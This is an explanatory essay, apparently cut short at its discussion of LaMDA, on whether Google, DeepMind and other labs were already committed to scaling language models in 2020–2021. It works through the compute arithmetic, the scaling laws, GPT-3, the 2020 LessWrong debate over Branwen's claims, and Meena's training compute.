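# Whether Google, DeepMind and other labs already took language-model scaling seriously in 2020–2021

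## How language models are scaled, and what GPT-3 showed

A language model is a neural network that predicts text, usually the next piece of it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large ones. In May 2020 OpenAI, an AI company in San Francisco, described GPT-3, a language model ten times the size of any earlier model of its kind. Some outside writers concluded that only OpenAI believed in making such models much larger, and some of their readers worried that saying so publicly would prompt richer companies, especially Google, to compete. The worry made sense only if those companies did not already take the idea seriously. Whether they did can be judged from what they built in 2020 and 2021, when they began, and how much computing they used.

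### Parameters, tokens and compute

Software first cuts text into tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. The web pages that OpenAI used for its early 2020 experiments contained 16 billion words, which came to 23 billion tokens. A language model takes a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. To generate text, a program picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again.

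The parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the network that turn the input into those probabilities. They start out more or less random. During training, a computer feeds the network real text, checks how much probability it gave to the token that came next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that probability higher. Researchers score a model by its loss, the average negative logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that came next. A model that always gave the right token a one-in-ten chance would have a loss of about 2.3, and a model that was always certain and right would have a loss of zero.

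Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). It follows from the number of parameters and the number of tokens. As a token passes forward through the network, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out the adjustments means a pass backward, at about twice the cost, so four more. With N parameters and D tokens, the compute C is therefore

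C ≈ 6ND

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and its training run covered 300 billion tokens:

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper in which OpenAI described GPT-3, gives a figure of 3.14 × 10²³ operations to train GPT-3, starting from a less rounded parameter count. A machine doing a thousand trillion operations every second would need ten years to complete them. The rule leaves out the operations the network uses to relate tokens to one another, which are usually less than a tenth of the total.

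Announcements mostly focus on parameter counts, which are often a poor guide to how much compute a model took to train. RoBERTa-Large, a 2019 Facebook model, has 355 million parameters, while one of the smaller versions of GPT-3 has 2.7 billion. Training them took roughly the same compute because RoBERTa-Large was trained on nearly seven times as many tokens.

A dense model, such as GPT-3, uses all its parameters on every token, while a sparse model (or mixture of experts) sends each token through only a small part of the network. A sparse model with a trillion parameters may therefore take less compute than a dense one with a fifth as many, so comparing their parameter counts is a poor way to judge which lab made the larger effort.

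### The scaling laws

Four months before GPT-3, in January 2020, a team mostly from OpenAI published measurements of how the loss changes with size. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained a long series of models, the smallest with 768 parameters and the largest with 1.5 billion. They found a power law: every time the model grows by a given factor, the loss shrinks by a fixed proportion. For a model with plenty of text and enough training,

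L(N) = (Nc / N)^0.076

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (excluding those that encode the vocabulary and the positions of tokens), and Nc is a constant the team fitted to its data. Doubling the parameters cuts the loss by about 5 percent, and a tenfold increase cuts it by about 16 percent. Similar laws held for the amount of text and for compute, while the network's depth relative to its width hardly mattered. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trend ending at the top of their range, though they noted that it must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

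Because of this regularity, a lab could train small, cheap models and use the trend to forecast a large model's loss before paying to train it. OpenAI did this, and the GPT-3 paper credits Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish with the initial prediction that a giant language model would keep improving. But the gains are expensive, since each doubling lowers the loss by only 5 percent, and the formula doesn't show what that reduction is worth.

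Kaplan and colleagues also concluded that most of a growing compute budget should go to a larger model rather than more text. On their figures, a lab with ten times the compute should make its model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. GPT-3 fits that approach, and so do several of the large dense models that other labs trained over the next two years. Parameter counts in these models grew a great deal, while the training data stayed at around 300 billion tokens.

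In 2022 DeepMind, the London AI lab owned by Google's parent company, showed that this balance was wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and found that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. By their estimate, a model of GPT-3's size should be trained on roughly 4 trillion tokens, some thirteen times as many as GPT-3 was. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. That took about the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on nearly every test, and scored 67.6 percent on a broad set of exam questions against Gopher's 60. The comparison covered only one pair of models at full scale, but the gap was wide. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling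 Laws* (2024) traces part of the disagreement with the older law to a difference in counting, since the OpenAI team left the vocabulary parameters out of its compute figures and the DeepMind team included them.

The large models of 2020 and 2021 thus had too many parameters for the compute used to train them. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, took nearly twice as much compute to train as GPT-3, with 175 billion, so ranking labs' models by parameter count would put these two in the wrong order for compute.

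### GPT-3

OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper on May 28, 2020. The model had nearly the same design as GPT-2, the company's 2019 model, and Brown and colleagues describe their method as a fairly direct enlargement of the model, the data and the length of training. GPT-3 replaced Microsoft's *Turing-NLG*, announced in February 2020, as the largest dense language model.

| Dense model | Developer | Published | Parameters |
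|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | 2019 | 1.5 billion |
| Megatron-LM | Nvidia | 2019 | 8 billion |
| T5 | Google | 2019 | 11 billion |
| Turing-NLG | Microsoft | February 2020 | 17 billion |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 billion |

Companies other than OpenAI set the last three size records before GPT-3. Sparse models had already reached 100 billion parameters, so Brown and colleagues claim their tenfold lead only over "non-sparse" models. GPT-3 also used between nine and ten times as much compute as T5.

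GPT-3's abilities were more surprising than its size. At the time, engineers usually adapted a language model to a task by fine-tuning it, which meant training it further on thousands of labeled examples of that task and changing its parameters. With GPT-3, the user could instead put an instruction or some worked examples, typically ten to a hundred, in the prompt, the text that the model continues. The model could then attempt the task with its parameters unchanged. Brown and colleagues call this in-context learning. GPT-2 had shown limited signs of this ability, but its results were far below those of fine-tuned models.

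One of their tests, LAMBADA, shows how putting examples in the prompt works and why model size mattered. The model has to supply the last word of a passage, but an ordinary language model can't tell that the answer must be a single word that ends the sentence. GPT-3 got 76 percent right without examples. It got 86 percent when the prompt first showed it several passages with a blank and the missing word filled in. The previous record, set by Turing-NLG, was 68 percent. The same examples made the smallest version of GPT-3 do worse. Many of the test passages were in GPT-3's training data, although the team's own check suggested that this made little difference to the score.

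Before GPT-3, other researchers had pointed out that roughly doubling the size of the leading model, from Megatron-LM to Turing-NLG, had improved results on LAMBADA by only 1.5 percent. They argued that adding ever more hardware and data was not the way forward. GPT-3's result on LAMBADA was a direct response to that argument.

Results on other tests were mixed. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 71 percent with examples in the prompt, while a fine-tuned T5 scored 50. On Natural Questions, a similar test that depends more on fine details from Wikipedia, T5 scored 34.5 percent and GPT-3 29.9. GPT-3 also did badly at judging whether one statement follows from another. But the loss continued to follow the power law for another two orders of magnitude of compute, with at most a slight deviation at the end.

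The cost of training GPT-3 is uncertain. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, put the training run at about $5 million in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay that has since been revised. A range of $5 million to $33 million is more realistic, with $12 million as a central guess, and preliminary and failed runs may have brought the total computing cost to several times that. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), which covers the full development of GPT-3 and three later models, estimates that research staff accounted for 29 to 49 percent of the total cost and hardware for 47 to 64 percent. Although these sums are large for a research project, they are small for Google or Microsoft, so a shortage of money is not a good explanation if those companies did not build such a model first.

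On June 11, 2020, two weeks after the paper, OpenAI (2020) announced a commercial API that let other companies' software send text to its models and get a continuation back. Customers could "program" it, in the company's word, by showing it a few examples. Access began as a private beta that people had to apply to join. OpenAI did not release the models' parameters, in part so that it could cut off users who did harm. According to Branwen, the paper had met with little interest, and GPT-3 drew public notice only once people could try it.

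### Larger models do better, and the scaling hypothesis

By the middle of 2020 it was hard to deny that larger language models do better, and several labs had said so in print. Kaplan and colleagues expected that "larger language models will perform better and be more sample efficient", meaning that they would need less text to reach a given loss. Microsoft reported in February that models handled new tasks better when they were larger and trained on more varied text, and concluded that one large shared model made more sense than a separate model for every task. The company had in mind uses such as summarizing emails and answering questions in its Office programs. The claim that larger models do better is modest, because it concerns only the next model or two and tasks on which engineers can already measure performance.

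The scaling hypothesis goes much further. It is the view that training ever larger versions of simple networks is enough, or nearly enough, for general intelligence, the ability to handle the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. In Branwen's strong form of the hypothesis, researchers who have found a design that scales need only train larger networks, and more sophisticated behavior will emerge because it is the easiest way for the network to do well on all its data. Branwen also describes a weak form, in which researchers must still invent the right algorithms piece by piece, though each piece may then need a lot of compute.

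Branwen's argument for the strong form, as applied to text, starts with what a network still has to learn as its loss falls. The network first learns which letters are common, then how to spell, then which words tend to appear together. After that, its remaining errors occur where a good guess requires knowledge or reasoning, such as knowing whether ice cream melts in a freezer, or whether a character can speak ten sentences after dying. Such cases are rare, so getting them right barely lowers the average loss. A small drop in loss late in training can therefore reflect a large gain in ability, and a model that predicted every text as well as a person does would be hard to describe as lacking understanding.

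Branwen concedes that this argument doesn't guarantee that a real network will get there. It might need more text than exists, or it might go on absorbing facts without ever learning to reason. The scaling laws provided evidence on the first doubt, since the loss kept falling as predicted, but not on the second. In-context learning was the first striking evidence that a network could learn to reason, though a reader who looked at GPT-3's failures as well as its successes could still reasonably have reached either conclusion.

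A lab could accept the modest claim without accepting the hypothesis. Its managers could believe every number in the scaling laws, note that ten times the parameters lowers the loss by about one-sixth, and decide that 11 or 17 billion parameters was plenty for a search engine, or that cleverer algorithms were a better use of the money. Branwen, who was far more sympathetic to scaling than most, had taken the results of T5, Turing-NLG and others as a hint that the curves were starting to bend, and thought going beyond 100 billion parameters might be hard to justify.

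For the same reason, a large language model from Google or Microsoft in 2020 is good evidence that the company accepted the modest claim, but only weak evidence that it believed the hypothesis. Its spending is better evidence, because a lab that believed the hypothesis would have had reason to put a large and growing share of its compute into ever bigger models before any product needed them. A company without that level of commitment could still take scaling seriously enough to spend millions of dollars on it while ranking it below other work.

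## The 2020 claim that Google and DeepMind did not believe in scaling

Andy Jones's *Are We in an AI Overhang?* appeared in late July 2020 on LessWrong, an online forum where members often write about the dangers of advanced AI. The technology news site Slashdot ran an extract on July 28. Jones, a machine-learning researcher in London, used "overhang" to mean that people have been able to build a transformative AI system for some time but haven't, because nobody has realized that they can. Once somebody does, the system turns out to be much more capable than anyone expected. Jones feared that the world was in an overhang, and predicted that GPT-3 would trigger projects a hundred times larger at Google, Facebook and similar companies, "with timelines measured in months".

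The argument was mostly about money. Jones put GPT-3's computing bill at $5 million and guessed that labor cost another $10 million. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20 billion a year on research and development and a similar amount on capital projects, so any of them could afford a billion dollars for a model a hundred times larger. However, the scaling laws might break down at around three times GPT-3's compute, connecting hundreds of thousands of chips might be far harder than connecting 500, and several companies attempting the jump at once could exhaust Nvidia's supply. Jones still thought a further hundredfold or even thousandfold increase was plausible in the very near term. Executives only had to stop treating language processing as "cutesy blue-sky research" and start asking how soon it would make a profit.

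No project of that size appeared on that schedule, and nine months later Jones called the post shrill. But if Google had the money, it was odd that it had not already built a model like GPT-3.

### Branwen's account of the rival labs

A reader asked below the post what had stopped Google and DeepMind from training a model like GPT-3, perhaps in private. The reader noted that Google had invented the transformer, the network design that GPT-3 uses, and that nobody thought either company stupid. Gwern Branwen replied that they had no such model, as far as an outsider could tell, because they did not share the faith in scaling of Ilya Sutskever, Dario Amodei and others at OpenAI. Branwen meant both DeepMind and Google Brain, Google's own AI research group, which was then separate from DeepMind. Much of the comment reappears almost word for word in *The Scaling Hypothesis*.

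Branwen granted that the rivals had the budgets, the chips and the staff. By an OpenAI estimate that Branwen cites, DeepMind had already trained AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, with about half the compute used to train GPT-3. In Branwen's view the rivals lacked only "the courage of their convictions", which money could not buy.

Branwen's explanation differed for each lab. He considered Google Brain too practical and too focused on the short term to spend heavily on a speculative idea, although researcher Quoc Le's group sometimes surprised people. Google Brain had just described GShard, a very large sparse model for translation, but Branwen attributed this to the hope of using something like it in Google Translate.

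On this account, DeepMind did have a theory of general intelligence, but it led the lab away from models like GPT-3. Its researchers held the weak form of the scaling hypothesis and expected to reproduce the brain module by module. In the original comment, Branwen ascribed this view mainly to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, and said he was unsure what Shane Legg, another founder, now thought. In the essay, he ascribes it to DeepMind as a whole. As evidence, he cited DeepMind's interest in neuroscience and programs such as Agent57, an Atari player that combined many separate techniques. He argued that the lab had plenty of talent and secure funding from Google, so it was in no hurry and would never risk the company on one idea.

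One difficulty with this claim is that Branwen also wrote that DeepMind was willing to "pour on the gas" once someone had found a design that scaled on a hard problem, as it had with AlphaZero in board games and AlphaStar in the video game *StarCraft II*. GPT-3 was a public demonstration of such a design for language, so a lab that behaved as Branwen described should have been quick to copy it.

Branwen covered the other companies briefly, calling Facebook's AI lab and Tesla "irrelevant and uninterested" and Chinese companies "a question mark". He saw some interest in general intelligence in China and less hostility to it than in the West, and noted that Baidu had published an early paper on scaling in 2017. But he thought money for surveillance and online shopping was so plentiful there that other research might not be getting enough resources.

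OpenAI, by contrast, had neither DeepMind's headcount nor a patron like Google, and could not have beaten DeepMind with DeepMind's own methods. Branwen compared it to a startup that bets everything on knowing something others have missed. If the bet failed, OpenAI would have lost little, since it was going to be an also-ran anyway. This part of the argument is persuasive, and it holds even if OpenAI's rivals saw the potential of scaling, because a weak competitor has reason to take a long shot that a strong one can reasonably decline.

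### How much an outsider could tell

Branwen has revised the essay several times, so its passages date from different times. The judgment on Google Brain and DeepMind dates from the comment of summer 2020. Around the end of August, "a quarter year on from GPT-3", Branwen challenged readers to name one dense model as large as Microsoft's Turing-NLG, let alone larger than GPT-3. On October 26, 2020, Branwen added that no model had yet come near GPT-3 or even exceeded Turing-NLG's 17 billion parameters. That is true only of dense models, since GShard had 600 billion. The introduction, also from 2020, calls an arms race unlikely, but an editorial note from October 2025 reads "Roughly, yes" in answer to whether GPT-3 would start one.

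The October note is the most concrete evidence in the essay, but it is weaker than it looks because it counts only published models. A lab needs months to plan a very large model, train it and write it up. If GPT-3 had convinced a team at Google to build one in June, the team would have had little to show by October. The note would also leave out any model that a lab had finished but not announced. The five months without an announcement are therefore consistent with Branwen's theory, but also with a lab already working on such a model.

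Branwen's other evidence was the disdain for scaling among machine-learning researchers on Twitter and the criticism that met each OpenAI release from the first GPT onward. The reception of GPT-3 partly supports this. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), Branwen recalls that most researchers who noticed the GPT-3 paper thought it a disappointment, a huge expense for moderate gains in test scores. Opinion then changed within about half a year, and the October note dates from the middle of that change. Researchers who scoffed at scaling on Twitter were also seldom the people who decided how Google used its chips.

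### Reasons other than disbelief

Several readers proposed explanations in which Google was not mistaken. One could not think what Google would do with GPT-3. This reader thought it probably cost far more to run than Gmail's sentence-completion software, for little extra benefit, and that perhaps few people at Google could approve spending $15 million on a model. Branwen replied that a better model could produce better numerical summaries of web pages and advertisements, which should be worth billions at Google's size. Another reader pointed out that Google Search already used BERT, a far smaller language model that Google had published in 2018. Google evidently valued language models, but it could have judged that small ones were good enough.

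Someone else asked whether there was a better than 30 percent chance that Google was right, at least for the next five years, because better performance might be worth less than the compute it took. Jones put the chance at 30 percent or more but thought it made no difference, because a company with a 70 percent chance of being first to market with a world-changing technology would be mad not to risk a billion dollars. They agreed about what scaling might do but disagreed about what risks a large company should take. Branwen would have seen an executive who took the more cautious side as someone who did not believe in scaling.

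One commenter thought the evidence already counted against Branwen. Google Brain had produced T5, which the commenter estimated at eight times the size of GPT-2, only half a year after GPT-2, and had concluded that model size was a key part of progress. The commenter would not have been surprised if Google had built a trillion-parameter model by the end of the year. T5 is good evidence that by 2019 a team at Google had tested how size affects a language model and was pleased with the results. But T5 was a sixteenth of GPT-3's size, and it shows only that the team accepted the modest claim about larger models.

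In another discussion that August, a reader concluded from Branwen's comment that, without OpenAI, much larger models would probably not have come for years. A second reader disagreed, arguing that companies would keep building larger models because these did better than their competitors' models, whatever anyone there believed about intelligence. This reader thought that Nvidia had trained its 8-billion-parameter model almost as an afterthought, and that Microsoft had trained Turing-NLG largely to test its own training software. The reader argued that OpenAI's beliefs had let it make the jump all at once, while the other companies would get there one paper at a time, "at best a handful of years" behind.

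Branwen answered that a few years decide who arrives first, and that firms can neglect an obvious improvement for a very long time. *The Scaling Hypothesis* gives the example of AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the current era of AI in 2012. It says that a graduate student built AlexNet with two gaming graphics cards that had sold for $500 each, and that many companies could have paid for this years earlier but none did. The example is fair, though AlexNet had no famous predecessor for companies to copy, whereas every lab could look at GPT-3 in August 2020.

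By this stage, both sides expected other labs to build very large language models eventually. They still disagreed about how long it would take, and about whether a lab needed to believe in the scaling hypothesis to do it soon.

### The worry about publicity

Branwen's comment quickly found admirers. One, posting as DragonGod, planned to share it on Reddit and Hacker News. In response, another reader asked whether it was good for the comment to get much attention, writing that OpenAI was "more altruism-oriented than a typical AI research group" and that the comment was "essentially a persuasive essay for why other groups should compete with them". DragonGod replied that it had already spread a little. The science writer Michael Nielsen had shared it on Twitter, where it had 126 likes and 29 retweets.

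One respondent argued that executives needed no help to think of competing, since it was easy to ask, "Why the hell has our competitor got this transformative capability that we don't?" The respondent would have been very surprised if the leaders of Google Brain and DeepMind were not already fighting over it, and was more puzzled that OpenAI had released its API, which put compelling evidence of the technology in front of everyone.

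A further reply agreed that the thought was easy but said that little followed from it. Any carmaker could have decided in the past fifteen years that electric cars were the future, yet the traditional firms had been slow to switch, because "It takes a lot to turn the ship." Branwen agreed, adding that the carmakers had never seriously doubted the future of electric cars but had always thought it distant enough that a minor research program was sufficient for now.

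The comparison with carmakers partly supports the worry, because it means Google might have seen the point of GPT-3 and still done nothing until somebody pushed it to act. But if fifteen years of evidence about electric cars did not move a large carmaker, a pseudonymous forum comment of a few hundred words would probably not move Google either.

LessWrong's curator, who posts as habryka, had to decide whether to feature Jones's post, which would send it to many more people. Habryka praised Branwen's comment in particular, but was a little concerned that promoting the idea of an overhang might lead companies to act on it and scale up without regard for safety. After talking it over with others, habryka featured the post. When Jones asked why, habryka answered that the view was already fairly common among people in machine learning, so persuading a few more would change little. Habryka added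 that the post had already done well on Hacker News, that the extra readers would mostly be people who cared about safety, and that open discussion might even help the labs coordinate.

That reasoning was sensible, and it seems to conflict with Branwen's account. If the view was common in the field, the big labs presumably employed people who held it. Branwen could still have been right about their managers, but then the labs' problem had more to do with how they made decisions than with ignorance.

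### What the worry assumes

The worry needs three things to be true. The large labs must have underrated scaling in the summer of 2020, they must have been open to persuasion, and an outside essay must have been able to persuade them when GPT-3 had not. (It also takes for granted that OpenAI would handle the technology better than its competitors would, which is a separate argument.)

Only the first of these comes from Branwen, who flatly rejected the second. *The Scaling Hypothesis* says the rivals were "too hidebound and deeply philosophically wrong to ever admit fault" until it was too late to catch up. So the comment that some readers feared would prompt Google to act also predicted that Google would not act in time. To be alarmed by it, a reader had to accept Branwen's account of what the labs believed but not of how stubbornly they believed it. That is a possible position, but Branwen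 based both judgments on the same outside impressions.

The assumption about essays is the hardest to defend. Branwen opens the discussion of rival labs by quoting the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who held that the only secret of the atomic bomb worth keeping was that it could be built, because scientists who know that a problem has an answer are already halfway to finding it. By that standard, OpenAI gave the secret away when it published the GPT-3 paper, and again when it opened the API. OpenAI's papers had included the design, the model size, the compute and the scaling curves two months before Branwen's comment.

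OpenAI's papers described a method and its results, but an essay could add an argument about strategy. Branwen and Jones argued that the potential gains were enormous, the cost was trivial for a large company, and nobody else was pursuing them. An executive who would never read a technical paper might follow that argument. For the essay to have mattered, though, such an executive would have had to come across it, find it more convincing than the advice of the company's own researchers, and then redirect a budget. This is possible, but it ought to show in what people at the labs have said since.

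### Three accounts of the labs' behavior

A lab other than OpenAI might have built a very large language model in 2020 or 2021 because it was committed to scaling before GPT-3 appeared, because GPT-3 persuaded it to, or because outside commentary did. The record should look different under each explanation.

| Account | Start of the work | Compute | Stated reasons | Follow-through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
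| Already committed | Before May 28, 2020 | Rising steadily from earlier models | The lab's own earlier results | Larger models on the lab's own schedule |
| Moved by GPT-3 | In the months after the paper or the API | A sudden jump to about GPT-3's level | GPT-3, as a model to match or beat | Either a single copy or a lasting program |
| Moved by commentary | August 2020 or later | Plans for far more than GPT-3 | The essays, or the scaling hypothesis itself | A growing share of the budget, at the expense of other work |

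The compute column separates the last two accounts because the outside writers were discussing models much larger than GPT-3. Jones wrote of models a hundred times larger, and Branwen thought it possible and useful to scale to trillions of parameters, for perhaps $10 million to $100 million. An executive convinced by them would have had little reason to stop at GPT-3's 175 billion parameters.

The date a lab started work on a model is the best evidence of whether it was already committed to scaling or was reacting to GPT-3. Announcement dates are less reliable because a lab can announce a model many months after training ends, so a model published in 2021 may come from a project that began before GPT-3. The reasons given in a paper are also weaker evidence, because after May 2020 anyone publishing a large language model had to compare it with GPT-3, whether or not GPT-3 was the reason for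 building it.

Start dates are much less useful for distinguishing the effect of GPT-3 from that of the commentary, which came only two months later. Either could have prompted a project that began in autumn 2020. Testimony from people at a lab that an essay had changed their minds could help distinguish the two. Without it, GPT-3 is the better explanation, because researchers at every large lab had professional reasons to study the paper, while far fewer had reason to read LessWrong.

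Some labs may fit two accounts at once. A company could have trained moderately large models for years because they were useful, then multiplied its spending after GPT-3 showed how much further the method went. Such a company would probably have trained a series of smaller models before May 2020 and sharply increased its compute afterward. A lab that had the means to train a model of GPT-3's size but had not done so by the end of 2021 would fit none of the three accounts, and would be the best support for Branwen's original claim.

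## Google's chatbots, Meena and LaMDA

Google announced the chatbot Meena on January 28, 2020, four months before OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper. Meena had 2.6 billion parameters, fewer than Nvidia's Megatron-LM or Google's own T5, but Google used about a third as much compute to train it as OpenAI used for GPT-3. Google declined to release Meena or its successor, LaMDA.

### How Meena worked and how raters judged it

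*Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) describes how Google trained Meena on 40 billion words of public social media conversations. Meena learned to predict each message from up to seven messages before it, using 867 million such examples. To answer a user, it generated 20 candidate replies and picked the one it rated most probable. *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything* (Adiwardana and Luong, 2020) lists vague possible uses, such as making computers feel more human and helping people practice foreign languages.

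The team asked paid raters to judge whether each reply made sense in context and whether it was specific to that context. If someone says they love tennis, "That's nice" makes sense but would fit many other conversations, while a remark about Roger Federer is specific. Rating specificity stops a chatbot from scoring well with bland replies. To show this, the team tested a trivial program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Raters judged 70 percent of its replies sensible but none specific. DialoGPT, a neural chatbot from Microsoft, scored 62 percent for sensible replies.

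In the main test, people chatted freely with each bot, usually in about 100 conversations of 14 to 28 turns each. The score is the average of the two percentages.

| Speaker | Average of sensible and specific replies |
|---|---|
| People | 86% |
| Meena, full version | 79% |
| Meena, basic version | 72% |
| Mitsuku | 56% |
| Cleverbot | 56% |
| DialoGPT | 48% |
| XiaoIce | 31% |

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the rivals. XiaoIce, a Mandarin chatbot, is designed to keep users engaged over a long period, and the testers could use only a limited version. Mitsuku had won a well-known chatbot contest five times, but with a different version from the one on its website. The team also had to write its own software for choosing DialoGPT's replies. Even so, it is hard to attribute a 23-point lead to these details alone. Meena's last seven points, from 72 to 79, came from a better way of sampling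 replies and a rule against repetition, not from a larger model or longer training.

### Why the ratings were an argument for scaling

The paper's most important result for scaling concerns perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of ten is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The best version of Meena reached 10.2.

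Adiwardana and colleagues trained many versions of Meena, varying the number of layers, the network design and the length of training, and had people rate each one. The versions with lower perplexity got higher ratings. Perplexity accounted for 93 percent of the variation in ratings from free conversation and 94 percent in a second test with fixed prompts. This surprised the team, because earlier researchers had found that automatic scores for chatbots agreed poorly with human judgment.

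At the time, the leading chatbots relied on rules and components hand-built over many years. It was an open question whether a developer could instead take a single neural network and, in the Meena paper's words, "make it bigger". If people rate chatbots more highly as perplexity falls, and perplexity falls as models grow, then a larger model should talk better without any new conversational technique. OpenAI's scaling laws, published the same month, showed that perplexity does fall as models grow. Adiwardana and colleagues concluded that Meena had settled the question, and that lower perplexity alone might be enough to reach the human score of 86 percent.

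That conclusion went beyond the team's data. The versions differed in design as well as size, so the experiment did not by itself establish a scaling law. The team said it was unclear whether the trend would continue at lower perplexities. The fixed prompts were mostly small talk, with no arithmetic or difficult factual questions. The result supports the modest claim that larger models do better, but it is little evidence about whether scaling leads to general intelligence.

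The paper's acknowledgments thank OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever for comments on a draft. At least some people working on large language models at Google and OpenAI were reading each other's work before it was published.

### A third of GPT-3's compute

Google later published figures for Meena's training run in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021). The run, in December 2019, took 30 days on 1,024 TPU v3 chips, processors that Google designs for AI. It used 1.12 × 10²³ FLOP, which was 36 percent of GPT-3's total and more than Google used ten months later for Switch Transformer, a sparse model with 1.5 trillion parameters.

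GPT-3 has 67 times as many parameters as Meena. Meena's compute comes instead from the amount of text it processed. The training set held 61 billion tokens, and the model went through it 164 times, for a total of about 10 trillion tokens, some 33 times as many as GPT-3. (The 6ND rule gives a higher figure for Meena, about 1.6 × 10²³, probably because the model's design sends the earlier turns of a conversation through only a small part of the network.)

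The team used its chips inefficiently by training a small model for a very long time. DeepMind's 2022 scaling rule implies that the same compute would have been better used to train a model of around 30 billion parameters, larger than Turing-NLG, on some 600 billion tokens. So by the end of 2019 Google was already giving one research team enough compute for a record-breaking dense model.

Meena is therefore strong evidence that Google would use a lot of compute on a language model that wasn't tied to a product, but weaker evidence that Google wanted to make its models much bigger. Branwen's challenge to name a dense model as large as Turing-NLG was flawed because it measured size by parameters, which excluded Meena and made Google look less active than it was.

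### Noam Shazeer's case for a supercomputer

Some people at Google did want much bigger models. The clearest case is Noam Shazeer, a Google Brain engineer and co-inventor of the transformer. He was not an author of the Meena paper but joined the project afterward. In a talk at a chip conference, *Hot Chips Keynote* (Shazeer, 2025), he reused slides from 2018 that argued for very large language models.

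The slides went through the usual reasons for keeping language models small: large ones would fail to generalize, run too slowly and not fit in memory. Shazeer answered that the web offered trillions of words of text, that his team had written software to split a model across many processors, and that the remaining problem was the computer. He reasoned that training cost grows with the square of the number of parameters, since a larger model needs more operations per token and also more tokens. A model with a billion parameters, trained on a billion tokens, would keep a single cloud TPU busy for a day. A model with 100 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens needs 10,000 times as many operations:

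6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹¹ = 6 × 10²² FLOP

A machine would have to do 10¹⁷ operations a second to finish in a week, and the next slide read "So build a supercomputer".

This proposal came two years before the GPT-3 paper and called for a model more than half the size of GPT-3, with about a fifth of its compute. Shazeer also assumed that training text should grow in step with parameters, which was closer to DeepMind's 2022 finding than to OpenAI's 2020 advice, though he allowed far too few tokens per parameter. As evidence that size helped, he showed encyclopedia articles on Abraham Lincoln written by two models. The one with 33 million parameters described Lincoln as "an American voodoo activist", while the one with 5 billion wrote a fluent biography of a lawyer and president but got many facts wrong. In 2025 Shazeer added a slide reading "I Told You So" after the old ones.

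According to secondhand accounts, Shazeer also wrote an internal memo titled "MEENA Eats the World". The slides are better evidence of what he believed, because they include his arithmetic. He selected the slides in 2025, knowing how things had turned out, but hindsight doesn't easily explain a specific proposal for 100 billion parameters.

In a February 2025 interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*, Shazeer described a view close to the scaling hypothesis. He recalled that predicting the next word had struck him as "the best problem in the world" because it was simple to state, the web supplied almost unlimited training data, and a system that did it very well could "pretty much do anything". Jeff Dean, who led Google's research during the Meena period, gave a more practical account in the same interview. He said an early Google Brain project had trained an image network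 about 50 times larger than any before it and got much better results, which persuaded him that the group should keep making networks bigger.

Both men were speaking long afterward, when scaling had already succeeded. Still, their accounts and the amount of compute used to train Meena are strong evidence that at least someone with influence at Google Brain believed in scaling. Branwen's description of the group as practical and focused on the short term fits the company's executives better than it fits Shazeer.

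### Google's refusals to release the chatbot

The fullest account of what the executives did is Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a March 2023 report that first ran in *The Wall Street Journal*. It draws on current and former employees, many of them unnamed, who spoke a few months after ChatGPT had made Google look slow. They had reason to remember themselves as having been right, but a Google spokesman confirmed the central point, that the company had barred the chatbot from wider release.

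Daniel De Freitas, listed on the Meena paper as Daniel Adiwardana, started the chatbot as a side project around 2018. Some colleagues were nervous about it from the beginning because of Tay, a chatbot Microsoft had withdrawn in 2016 after users goaded it into expressing support for Hitler. After publishing the paper, the team asked to release Meena in some limited form, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. Gaurav Nemade, a product manager on the project until 2020, said that Google's leadership refused because Meena did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness.

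De Freitas and Shazeer kept asking Google to give outside researchers access, open a public demonstration, and build the chatbot into Google Assistant, which more than 500 million people used each month. The Assistant team ran experiments with it, but executives would not approve a public demonstration. The two men told colleagues that such chatbots would transform web search, so the executives had heard the commercial argument as well as the technical one.

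In late 2020, Timnit Gebru, a leading AI ethics researcher at Google, left after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Gebru said Google had fired her for refusing to retract it. Google denied firing her and said the research was not rigorous enough. The dispute made it harder for Google to release a large language model, because a release would have drawn attention to the risks Gebru had written about.

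### LaMDA

While these arguments went on, the team gave the chatbot more data and computing power and renamed it LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications). In May 2021 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, presented it at the company's annual conference with two recorded conversations, in which it played the dwarf planet Pluto and a paper airplane. Fox Business reported that researchers prepared the examples only days before, after a last-minute demonstration for Pichai. That suggests LaMDA was not at the center of Google's plans for the year.

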